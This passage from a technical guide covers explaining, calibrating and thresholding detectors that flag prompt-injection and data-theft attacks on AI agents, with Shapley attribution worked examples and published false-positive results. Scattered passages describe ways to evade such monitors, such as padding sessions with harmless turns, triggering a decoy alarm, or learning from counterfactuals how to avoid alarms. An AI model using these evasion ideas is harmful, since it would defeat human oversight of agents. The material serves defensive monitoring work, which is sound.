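The experiment would take little effort. Limiting each XGBoost tree to a depth of one split produces an additive model with one curve per feature. A depth of two adds interactions between pairs of features, and a depth of four gives the present detector. A team could train all three on the same sessions and compare their recall at the same false-positive rate, separately for each attack family. It should also hold back at least one family from training, so that the result doesn't depend entirely on familiar templates. If the depth-one version caught nearly as many attacks, there would be little reason to keep the present detector, whose 180 trees nobody can read.

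## Explaining one score from a tree model

A team that keeps a detector with 180 trees needs a separate method to explain the detector's scores. The usual choice is an attribution, which divides one score among the features. For the payroll alarm, it might assign 2.5 points to reading the sensitive file and 2.5 to the outside email. These numbers can be exact and still mislead an operator who wants to know what the score would have been without one of the two events.

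### Dividing a score among features

Attributions for tree models mostly use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the score. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the calculation as introducing the features one at a time. The software notes how much the expected score changes when it introduces each feature, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes. As a formula:

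φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_i is the amount credited to feature i, and M is the number of features. S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are available. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

An invented detector with two yes/no features shows how this works. Its scores are in log-odds, the scale on which boosted trees add up.

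| Sensitive read | External send | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −4 | 1.8% |
| Yes | No | −3 | 4.7% |
| No | Yes | −3 | 4.7% |
| Yes | Yes | +1 | 73% |

A session with neither feature scores −4, and a session with both scores +1. If the software adds the read first, the score rises from −4 to −3, a change of 1. If it adds the read after the send, the score rises from −3 to +1, a change of 4. The read gets the average of these changes, 2.5. The send also gets 2.5, and the amounts add up to the final score: −4 + 2.5 + 2.5 = +1.

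According to Lundberg and colleagues, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up to the score, a feature that never changes v gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This uniqueness is the main argument for using Shapley values, but all three properties depend on v, which a team still has to choose how to define.

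### How TreeSHAP computes the amounts

With 42 features, the formula covers about 4.4 trillion sets. TreeSHAP, the algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues present, reaches the same result much faster. For a single set S and a single tree, it would work like this:

1. Start at the top of the tree.
2. At a question about a feature in S, follow the branch that matches the session.
3. At a question about any other feature, follow both branches and weight each by the share of training cases that went down it.
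4. Add up the weighted leaf values. The total is v(S) for this tree.

TreeSHAP does this for all sets at once. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains that only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's contribution. In Yu and colleagues' detector, a path has at most four features. The algorithm therefore tracks the proportion of sets of each size that reaches each leaf. It needs the sizes because the weights in the formula depend on them. It then adds the amounts across trees.

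For 180 trees with 16 leaves and four levels each, the calculation takes on the order of 46,000 steps, compared with about 5 × 10¹⁷ for the direct method. It uses no sampling, so the result has no random error.

Suppose the invented detector is a single tree and a quarter of the training cases reached each of its four leaves. If no features are known, the expected score is the average of the leaves, −2.25. If only the read is known, it is the average of −3 and +1, which is −1. The read therefore adds 1.25 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 1.625. The send gets the same. The session and its score are unchanged, but each feature now gets 1.625 points instead of 2.5 because the baseline has changed.

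Without the averaging, the amounts would depend on the order of the questions in the tree. An older shortcut, which Lundberg and colleagues call the Saabas method, uses only that order. If the question about the read comes first in the same tree, the read gets 1.25 and the send gets 2. Putting the question about the send first would leave the predictions identical but swap the two amounts.

### Choosing the comparison cases

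Every attribution explains why a session scored higher or lower than some baseline. The version of TreeSHAP described above, called path-dependent, uses the training cases as its baseline. A team that explains an XGBoost detector with the shap software will often get this version, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that shap then calls XGBoost's own code. As with the curves of an explainable boosting machine, this baseline doesn't represent ordinary activity if many of the training sessions were attacks.

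Path-dependent values also have a subtler weakness. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) points out that the weights at each question come only from the training cases that reached it. Deep in a tree, those cases may be few and unusual.

The alternative is to choose a background set of complete cases. The software combines the session's values for the features in S with a background case's values for the rest, scores this hybrid, and averages the scores over the background cases. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that the resulting attributions equal the average of the attributions computed against each background case separately. So the team can choose background cases that suit the operator's question.

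Suppose the operator wants to know how this session differs from an ordinary payroll session, in which the agent reads the same file but sends nothing outside. The read is the same in both sessions, so the explanation attributes none of the difference in score to it.

| Compared with | Baseline | Sensitive read | External send | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A session with neither | −4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +1 |
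| The training cases | −2.25 | 1.625 | 1.625 | +1 |
| An ordinary payroll session | −3 | 0 | 4 | +1 |

The last row would probably be the most useful to someone who knows that this agent opens the payroll file every month. But the email is worrying mainly because of what the agent read beforehand, so showing that row alone would be risky. The row for the training cases has a different problem. Its baseline of −2.25 doesn't match any session that could occur. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make a general version of this complaint in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

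Merrick and Taly show how the choice of comparison group changes an explanation, using a real loan model that gave a rejected applicant a default risk of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were each assigned a contribution of 0.00. When the comparison was only with accepted applications, they were each assigned 0.02 to 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest contribution both times. For an alarm, the closest equivalent to accepted applications would be sessions of the same kind that the system allowed.

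When features are correlated, some methods can credit a feature that the model does not use, because they estimate v(S) from cases that share the values in S, which preserves the correlations. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that uses only whether an applicant is male. In their invented data every good lifter is male, so such a method assigned 0.05 each to being male and being a good lifter.

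Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither treatment is right in general. In a loan test, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from the method that breaks correlations. In a test on cancer genes, where the aim was to find real causes, the method that keeps correlations did better. An operator usually needs to know what the detector responded to, which favours breaking the correlations.

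### When the combination is the evidence

Suppose the alarm shows +2.5 for each feature, and the operator finds out that the file wasn't really sensitive. The detector scores a session with only the external send at −3, or 4.7%. The operator, however, would naturally subtract 2.5 from the alarm's score of +1 and get −1.5, or 18%. An operator might reasonably keep investigating at 18% and stop at 4.7%.

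The read's attribution of 2.5 points is correct as an average of the 1 point it added in one order and the 4 it added in the other. But the display doesn't show that the two events are weak evidence separately and strong evidence together.

Equal shares feel natural, so it is easy to mistake a feature's share for the amount the score would fall without it. Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people to divide a "sickness score" among symptoms. In one model, a fever added 2 points, a cough added 2, and having both added another 6. The participants' consensus matched the Shapley values, which are 5 for each symptom. But if the fever went away, the score would fall from 10 to 2, not to 5. The researchers asked participants only to divide credit, not to predict the score.

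Interaction values repair the display by giving the combination its own line. For two features, the interaction is

v(both) − v(read) − v(send) + v(neither) = 1 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 3

The alarm could then show a baseline of −4, +1 for the read, +1 for the send and +3 for the two together, which total 1. To find the score without the read, the operator subtracts 1 and 3 from that total and correctly gets −3. The method of Lundberg and colleagues splits each interaction equally between two cells of a table, so the display should add the halves first.

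Pairwise interaction values can mislead when three or more events interact. Suppose three events, one of which is opening the payroll file, add 6 points when all of them occur and nothing otherwise. Pairwise values credit +3 to each pair and −1 to each event. An operator would conclude that opening the payroll file lowered the risk, which it never does. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) provides an algorithm for computing interactions of any order. Adding the three-way interaction can remove the misleading negative values, but a longer list of terms would be harder to read during triage.

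A sentence that works like a rule is often better: "The agent read the payroll file and now proposes to email an outside address. The detector scores either event alone at 5% and the two together at 73%." The software can get these figures by rescoring the session with each event removed, without dividing the score among the events. Three events have eight combinations, which would take about 37 milliseconds to score at the 4.6 milliseconds per score that Yu and colleagues report. That is quick enough for an alarm that a person will read.

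### Other ways to explain an alarm

Reason codes are short standard phrases for the main causes of a score. Lenders use them to tell applicants why they were refused ("too many recently opened accounts"), and payment-fraud teams attach similar phrases to suspicious transactions. To produce them for an agent's score, a team would group the features by log event, rank the groups by their contribution, and attach a fixed phrase to the top few. *FinHarness* (2026) describes a monitor for finance agents that does something similar at each user turn. It writes a message that lists the turn and the named signals, such as coercion and false reference, with a strength for each, but it sends the message to the agent as evidence rather than to a person.

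Reason codes are quick to read, and a team can count them, link each to a playbook and see which ones appear most often in false alarms. But any error in the ranking used to choose the codes carries over to them. A fixed list may also have no phrase for a new kind of attack, so it should include "no standard reason" to keep the software from choosing the closest wrong phrase.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have prevented the alarm, such as "no alarm if the recipient were known". The software changes one fact, recomputes every feature that depends on it and scores the session again. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with Shapley values, which don't correspond to any specific change. In lending, counterfactuals help applicants change their situation, while here they help an operator find a fact worth checking. If the recipient turns out to be the company's new auditor, the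 alarm may be a benign trigger.

The alarm should therefore offer counterfactuals about facts that someone can look up. "No alarm if the session were shorter" may be true, but it gives the operator nothing to do. A counterfactual also describes only the detector's behaviour, so an action that would not raise an alarm can still be dangerous. For example, an email to a known supplier is dangerous if an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox. Showing counterfactuals to the agent's user would be unwise, because the user may be the attacker and would learn how to avoid the next alarm.

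A surrogate tree is a small decision tree trained to imitate the detector's scores. A path through one tree with three levels is easy to follow, while reporting the detector's decision path through 180 trees isn't helpful, as Lundberg and colleagues say of large models generally. The team has to measure how often the surrogate agrees with the detector, and it should check alarms in particular. If only 1% of turns raise an alarm, a surrogate that never raises one still agrees with the detector 99% of the time.

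When the small surrogate tree disagrees with the detector about a session, the alarm shouldn't show the tree's path. If the two almost never disagree, even on alarms, the team could consider using the tree as the detector.

The last option is to show how each feature's attribution has changed since the previous turn. If the comparison cases stay the same, these changes add up to the change in the score, so they help identify the event that set off the alarm. In the payroll session, the two-feature detector would score the four turns at −4, −3, −3 and +1.

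Plain attributions give the read 1 point at turn 3 and 2.5 at turn 4, although nothing about the read has changed. The extra 1.5 points are half of its interaction with the email. With interaction values, the read keeps its 1 point, and turn 4 adds 1 for the email and 3 for the combination, which is much closer to what happened in the session.

| Explanation | What the payroll alarm could show | Best use |
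|---|---|---|
| Reason codes | "Outside email after confidential read. New recipient." | Sorting the queue |
| Counterfactual | "No alarm if the recipient were known." | Checking for a benign trigger |
| Surrogate path | "Confidential read: yes. Outside recipient: yes. Email requested: no. Result: high." | Training staff and writing playbooks |
| Change since the last turn | "The score rose from 5% to 73% at turn 4, when the agent proposed the email." | Finding where to start in a long session |

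The first alert could show a reason code and the turn that raised the score, and operators who open the case could then see the counterfactual. The alert still has to show the supplier's web page from turn 1 separately, because the page adds no points to the two-feature detector's score.

### Published objections and the replies

Near-duplicate features can change every feature's share of the credit. Kumar and colleagues work through the case of a model that gains an exact copy of one of its features. In the invented detector, the copy might be "recipient is outside the organisation", which is true exactly when there is an external send. With a method that keeps correlations, the read's share rises from 2.5 to 3, while the send and its copy get 1 each. The read now looks three times as important as the send, even though the detector's scores haven't changed.

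Adding the two copies together afterwards gives 2, not the original 2.5. Grouping the features before the calculation, so that everything describing one log event counts as a single player, restores 2.5 for each event. Kumar and colleagues also discuss a proposal to credit causes ahead of their effects, but object that the results then depend heavily on prior knowledge of the causes. This may be less of a problem for agents, because developers know which features they computed from which events.

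A more fundamental objection is that attributions may not reveal how a model behaves. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for moderately rich classes of model, a family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example in which a model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², so a person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score. The attribution for x is positive, so the person may think a larger x would help, but any change would lower the score. An operator could misread a positive share for "turns between read and send" in the same way.

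*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that, for some classifiers, Shapley values rank features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction above features that matter. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), compares Shapley values with exact methods that select the relevant features but don't quantify how much each one contributes.

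These proofs show that the failures are possible, but a team can't infer from them how often its own detector's attributions would mislead anyone. They are still a good reason not to let operators use the amounts to predict what the detector would do. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question and then evaluating the model repeatedly, as the rule-like sentence and the counterfactual both do. Boosted trees can run these evaluations quickly, so this objection is easier to address here than with a large neural network.

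Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared most about whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the score. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses described either falling back on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. An operator with five minutes per case is unlikely to resolve these disagreements any better.

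Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Merrick and Taly tested a model that recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. For an applicant who was both, one exact Shapley method credited 0.47 to lifting and 0.03 to being male, while another credited 0.375 to each. The first accounted for 90% of the applicants being male and the second treated all combinations as equally likely, so the two results are defensible answers to different questions.

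Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A sensible response for a security team is to choose one method and one comparison before release and name the comparison in the alarm. This determines which explanation the operator sees but doesn't guarantee that it is the best one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that one feature's share can depend on another feature's value in a tree model but not in a linear model. Operators may therefore see different reasons after a change of model, even if accuracy stays the same.

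Someone can also manipulate explanations on purpose. Methods that break correlations have to score hybrid inputs that could never occur, such as a session with no sensitive read but a read-to-send distance of 2. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others exploited this by building a model that discriminates illegally on real cases but behaves differently on the hybrids, so that its explanations look fair.

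A team that trains its own detector has little reason to fool itself like this, but a vendor might want to hide what its product relies on. The buyer's best protection is to test the detector on realistic sessions. An outside attacker normally can't rewrite the detector, but can influence the features. For example, an attacker could cause many failed actions, hoping that the alarm's top reason looks like a malfunction. Showing the riskiest proposed action in every alarm, whatever its share of the score, would limit the damage.

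### Checks before release

The most direct check is to remove the evidence listed for an alarm and see whether the score falls. This tests faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasons drive the score. Lundberg and colleagues included several versions of this test among the 21 measures they used to compare explanation methods. They hid the highest-ranked features by replacing them with average values, values from random training cases, or estimates based on the other features. TreeSHAP did best overall, both on kidney patient records and on two synthetic datasets. But each way of hiding a feature has drawbacks. For example, average values can produce impossible cases, and estimates from other features favor methods that credit correlated features.

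For agents, it is better to edit the log and recompute the features than to change one feature directly. Deleting turn 2 from the payroll session removes the sensitive read, lowers cumulative risk from 7 to 4, reduces the action burst from 2/3 to 1/3, and leaves no read-to-send distance. Setting only the "sensitive file" flag to 0 would leave the other three values unchanged, so the detector would score a session whose features contradict each other.

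A team could run the check on a few hundred stored alarms as follows:

1. Remove the event that the alarm names first, recompute the features and record the new score.
2. Restore the event, remove a randomly chosen one instead, and record that score too.
3. Compare how often each removal takes the score below the alarm threshold.
4. Keep only the named events, remove the rest, and see whether the score stays high.

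The random removals are necessary because deleting almost anything from a short session may lower its score. The last step is necessary because some events are redundant. If the agent read two confidential files, removing either one may leave the score unchanged even though the reads matter, and a team that ran only the first step would wrongly conclude that the explanation was unfaithful. Removing both reads together, or keeping only the reads and the email, is a fairer test.

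A team should also check that the reasons are stable, meaning that they stay the same when they should. Rerunning TreeSHAP on the same model and session with the same background cases reveals little, because it always returns the same amounts. The team should also draw a new sample of background cases, retrain the detector with a different random seed, and make harmless edits to the session, such as adding a routine web fetch, checking the reasons after each change.

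The choice of background sample can greatly affect an explanation. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of hourly bicycle rentals using 100 comparison cases. The hour of the day received an attribution of −10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the direction was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. That small average was still misleading, because the hour had the largest effect in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. A team should look at the spread of effects across comparisons as well as the average, and may need to split the comparison cases into groups.

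To compare two runs, Krishna and colleagues propose measures that suit a short list of reasons. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both explanations contain. If an alarm shows three reasons and a rerun gives two of them again, agreement is 2/3. Other measures also require the same order or the same direction. The most serious failure is a reason that changes direction, since an operator could take evidence of an attack for evidence of safety. If two reasons only swap places between runs, the alarm can list both events without ranking them.

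## Setting thresholds and estimating how many alarms will be false

Faithful explanations don't help operators much if nearly every alarm is false. When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are false depends mainly on the detector's false-positive rate, which can change a lot between test data and live traffic.

### False positives on realistic traffic

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested GradSafe, which detects harmful prompts to chatbots. GradSafe calculates how a language model's parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to answer a prompt with "Sure". The score is high if that change resembles the average change for known harmful prompts. The researchers scored up to three consecutive user messages at a time and used the highest result as the conversation's score.

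Every test used the same 537 human-written attacks, and only the harmless conversations changed. The AUC was 0.98 with 183 synthetic conversations, which a language model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel, and 0.76 with 2,000 real chatbot conversations. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic data flagged 8.7% of the harmless synthetic conversations but 90.9% of the real ones.

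Conversation length may explain part of the gap, because most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns. Some of the real conversations also contained jailbreak templates, which are stock texts for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The researchers kept them because real traffic includes such text. A few of the "false" alarms may therefore have been justified, but that could hardly explain a rate above 90%.

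GradSafe reads chat messages rather than an agent's actions, so these numbers don't carry over to a per-turn detector. Yu and colleagues tested their detector only on sessions generated from templates, and they don't report how their threshold performs on real ones.

Some detectors do much better on agents' data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on agents' tool outputs. To make sure the outputs were harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task in two benchmarks, without any attack or language model. AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, supplied 339 outputs from 97 tasks. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, supplied 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks. The table shows five of the detectors at their default thresholds. A task counts as affected if the detector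 flagged any of its outputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks affected | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |

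PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a message that said only "Password updated." ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so a team that tested it on such text would not have expected a 30% false alarm rate on tool outputs. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark usually raised many on the other, although Prompt Guard 1 was an exception. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 outputs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, because the upper limit after zero false alarms in n cases is about 3/n (at 95% confidence).

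A published "false-positive rate" may also measure something other than false alarms. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares six defences on AgentDojo and reports rates from 37% for its own system to 90% for one called Sentinel. The paper defines the rate in the usual way, but every figure is exactly 100% minus the share of tasks the agent completed, which the paper lists in another table. An agent with no defence has a rate of 43%, though it has nothing that could raise an alarm.

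These figures therefore count tasks that failed for any reason, which makes them unsuitable for predicting the number of alarms in a queue. They still allow a rough comparison of the defences. With Sentinel, about 47 more tasks in every 100 failed than with no defence, while the researchers' own system had slightly fewer failures than the undefended agent.

Recall is also likely to be lower in use than in any of these tests, because attackers adapt to detectors they know about.

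### What a low base rate does to precision

If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Corll reports that the peak-and-accumulation formula had a precision of 81.5% on test data in which about one conversation in 18 was an attack. The table shows how precise that formula and Yu and colleagues' boosted trees would be if one case in 1,000 were an attack.

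| | Corll, per 100,000 conversations | Yu and colleagues, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks flagged | 91 | 66 |
| Benign cases flagged | 1,201 | 7,326 |
| Precision | 7.0% | 0.9% |

The second column assumes that half of the roughly 6,000 partial sessions tested by Yu and colleagues were adversarial. They report a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.66, but not how many of the sessions were adversarial. An even split gives a false-positive rate of 0.66 × 0.10/0.90, or about 7.3%. The real split may have been less even. The test set contained 1,200 attacks of two to four turns each, which would have supplied about 3,900 of the partial sessions if the four attack families were equally common. The false-positive rate would then be nearly 14% and the precision about 0.5%.

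The columns also don't show which detector is better, since one counts conversations and the other counts turns, and the attacks were different.

This fall in precision follows from arithmetic and affects good detectors too. Shire and Kim report that one of their fine-tuned detectors has a precision of 0.893 when one prompt in 10 is an attack, but 0.070 when one in 1,000 is.

A precision of 7% can still be useful, because an operator would read about 14 alarms to find one attack instead of 1,000 conversations. But an operator who has just closed 13 false alarms may not read the next one carefully. For half of the alarms to be right, a detector with 90% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, or one-thirteenth of Corll's. Showing that a detector is this good would require testing it on over 3,000 benign cases without a false alarm.

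The one-in-1,000 figure is a convenient guess. If attacks were ten times rarer, Corll's precision would fall to about 0.8%. A team that doesn't know its base rate should calculate precision for several plausible values.

### Scoring every turn

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of benign turns and its errors are independent, the share of benign sessions with a false alarm rises from nearly 10% at ten turns to 18% at 20:

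1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 = 0.18

In practice, errors on different turns aren't independent, because much of the detector's input carries over from one turn to the next. In the payroll session, cumulative risk stays high after the agent reads the file. The user, the task and the web pages in the agent's context also stay the same, so whatever caused an error at turn 5 may cause another at turn 6.

An agent's habits can also make errors correlated across sessions. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for catching data theft through an agent's stored memory. On benign data, it flagged every session in which the agent recalled something from memory and then sent a message, and no others. An agent that recalls a deadline from memory and emails it to the team would trigger the alarm every time. The false-positive rate therefore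 depended on how often each model followed this sequence.

Clustering changes how many sessions have a false alarm, but not the total number of falsely flagged turns. A 1% false-positive rate produces an average of 0.2 false flags per 20-turn session. The share of sessions with a false alarm would be 1% if the detector flagged every turn in a few sessions and none in the rest, and 20% if no session had more than one flag. The 18% figure is therefore close to the worst case.

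In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 1 wrongly flagged similar shares of AgentDojo outputs, but ProtectAI v2's errors affected 69% of tasks and Prompt Guard 1's affected 54%. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, independent errors would have affected a little over 70% of tasks for either detector. Prompt Guard 1's errors evidently clustered more within tasks, which a team could not have learned from the rate per output.

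It makes sense to open one alarm per session and update it, so that operators don't get a new alarm for every flagged turn. The update should still notify them when something new happens, such as an email sent after a file read. Otherwise, an attacker could set off a harmless-looking alarm early in the session, wait for the operator to close it, and carry on unnoticed.

Repeated scoring gives the detector more chances to catch an attack, but it also gives long benign sessions more chances to cross the threshold. Sheta and colleagues recommend taking session length into account. A team could do this by raising the threshold as a session gets longer, but an attacker could then pad a session with harmless turns to get a more lenient threshold.

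### Turning scores into probabilities

Scores are calibrated if they match how often attacks occur, so about 80% of the turns that score 0.8 belong to attacks. A high AUC doesn't guarantee calibration, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing calibrated scores by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but about 80% of the turns that score 0.08 would then belong to attacks.

A reliability diagram shows how well a detector is calibrated. To draw one, a team sorts labelled turns into groups by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Each group becomes a point, with its average score on the horizontal axis and the share of its turns that are attacks on the vertical axis. If the detector is well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. Suppose a group of 500 turns has an average score of 0.85, but only 300 of them are attacks. Its point is at a height of 0.60, below the diagonal,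 so the scores in this group are too high.

Two common methods correct the scores without retraining the detector. Both need labelled cases that the detector did not see in training.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

where s is the detector's score, p is the corrected probability, and a and b are two numbers chosen to fit the labels. For boosted trees, s would normally be the score in log-odds. With only two numbers to fit, the method needs relatively little data, but it can't correct errors that don't follow such a curve.

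Isotonic regression requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose four equal-sized groups, from lowest score to highest, contain 10%, 30%, 20% and 60% attacks. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 25%. The resulting step function can fit almost any rising pattern, but with few cases it may also fit chance variation.

Both methods are easy to audit, since one comes down to two numbers and the other to a look-up table. They also leave the order of the scores intact, apart from ties where isotonic regression merges groups. (Platt scaling would reverse the order if a were negative, but that would mean that the detector ranked attacks below benign cases.)

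Neither method corrects for a difference in base rates between the calibration data and live traffic. If half of the labelled cases are attacks, the corrected probabilities apply to a world in which half of all cases are attacks. To convert them, the team multiplies the odds by a ratio:

odds in use = odds in the calibration data × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of attacks in the calibration data, and π is the share in deployment. If π₀ is one-half and π is one in 1,000, the odds of an attack shrink by a factor of 999.

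| Calibrated on half-adversarial data | Probability at one attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.91 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

An operator who read a score of 0.91 as a 91% chance of an attack would overestimate the chance by a factor of about 90. In a logistic regression, correcting the score means subtracting about 6.9 from the starting value. The weights stay the same, so the reasons shown in the alarm don't change.

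The formula assumes that only the mix of attacks and benign cases differs. In the GradSafe test, the harmless conversations were also different, and adjusting for the base rate would not have corrected that. Calibration also requires both real benign turns and attacks, and attacks are scarce. If one turn in 1,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 turns contains only about ten, far too few for a reliability diagram. A practical compromise is to combine real benign turns with staged attacks, correct for the mix, and then compare the probabilities with operators' verdicts over several months.

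### A threshold based on costs

If the probabilities are about right, a team can derive a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a case is an attack, C_FP the cost of investigating a false alarm and C_FN the cost of missing an attack. Investigating has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, because the effort is wasted only if there was no attack. Ignoring the case has an expected cost of pC_FN. Investigating is cheaper when

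(1 − p)C_FP < pC_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091, so an alarm can be worth investigating even when it is probably false.

The threshold of 0.091 applies to the probability that a turn is an attack in actual use. If the score was calibrated on data in which half the turns were adversarial, that probability corresponds to a score of about 0.990. A team that applied 0.091 directly to the uncorrected score would raise alarms about turns whose chance of being an attack is as low as one in 10,000.

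Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested this threshold on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic, treating each record as an alert. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They compared displays showing a plain prediction, a raw confidence figure, and a calibrated probability with a recommendation based on error penalties. The penalty was 1 for each false alarm and 10 for each missed attack.

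No operator saw any of these displays. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the operators and represented each display by a fixed rule for escalating alerts.

| Model | Rule for escalating | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
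| Logistic regression | Calibrated score of at least 0.091 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score of at least 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw score of at least 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated score of at least 0.091 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost-based rule reduced cost by 83% for the logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, compared with the 0.5 rule. This shows that a lower threshold reduces cost when misses are expensive. It can't show that a better display improves decisions, because the simulation assumes that people who see a raw confidence figure wait until it reaches 0.7 before acting. The paper outlines a 40-participant study of the displays but leaves it to future work.

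The simulation's cost-based rule changed both the calibration and the threshold, so the table doesn't show how much calibration contributed. The paper describes the 0.7 rule as worse than the 0.5 rule, but for the random forest it had a slightly lower cost. The simulation also includes a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, those with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, but this rule can never have an effect because those alerts are already well above the 0.091 threshold.

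Attacks were also very common in this data. With the logistic regression, moving from the 0.5 rule to the cost-based rule caught 21,407 more attacks and added 7,437 false alarms, or nearly three extra attacks for each extra false alarm. In a live queue, the extra false alarms would usually far outnumber the extra attacks.

Choosing the costs is difficult too. Chowdhury and Tanvir say their result held for ratios from 5:1 to 20:1, but stolen payroll data could easily cost a company more than 20 wasted investigations. At 1,000:1, the threshold would be about 0.001. If one turn in 1,000 is an attack, the average turn would be right at the threshold, and no team could investigate that many turns. The formula doesn't account for operators' limited time.

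### Starting from the number of alarms a team can review

A team can avoid this problem by first deciding how many alarms it can review properly in a day. In an invented example, two analysts each have 200 minutes a day for alarms about agents, and a careful review takes ten minutes. Together they can review 40 alarms a day. The organisation's agents run 2,000 sessions a day, and about two of those sessions are attacks.

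1. Run the detector silently for several weeks. It scores live traffic but raises no alarms, and the team stores the highest score of each session. Someone should look through the top scores in case they include real attacks.
2. Choose the threshold that 2% of sessions exceed, which gives 40 alarms a day.
3. Check the threshold on later days. Liu sets each detector's threshold on the same benign outputs used to evaluate it, and points out that this favours the detectors and that a real deployment would have to choose in advance.
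4. Run staged attacks to estimate recall at this threshold. If the detector catches 70%, the 40 alarms will include 1.4 attacks on an average day, a precision of 3.5%. About three attacks will get through every five days, and whoever sets the team's budget should know that.
5. Compare the result with the cost threshold. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, 3.5% is well below 9.1%, and the team should probably review fewer alarms. If a miss costs 100 times as much, the cost threshold is 1%. Should even the weakest of the 40 alarms exceed that, the team has a good argument for more staff or a better detector.

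The sample in step 1 has to be large. *PVDetector* (2026), a paper on a detector for single-purpose agents, uses 100 benign queries to set a threshold with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. If a team picks the lowest threshold that only one of 100 queries exceeds, the true false-positive rate will average about 2%, with roughly a one-in-five chance of being above 3%. A team that planned for 20 false alarms a day from 2,000 sessions could then get more than 60.

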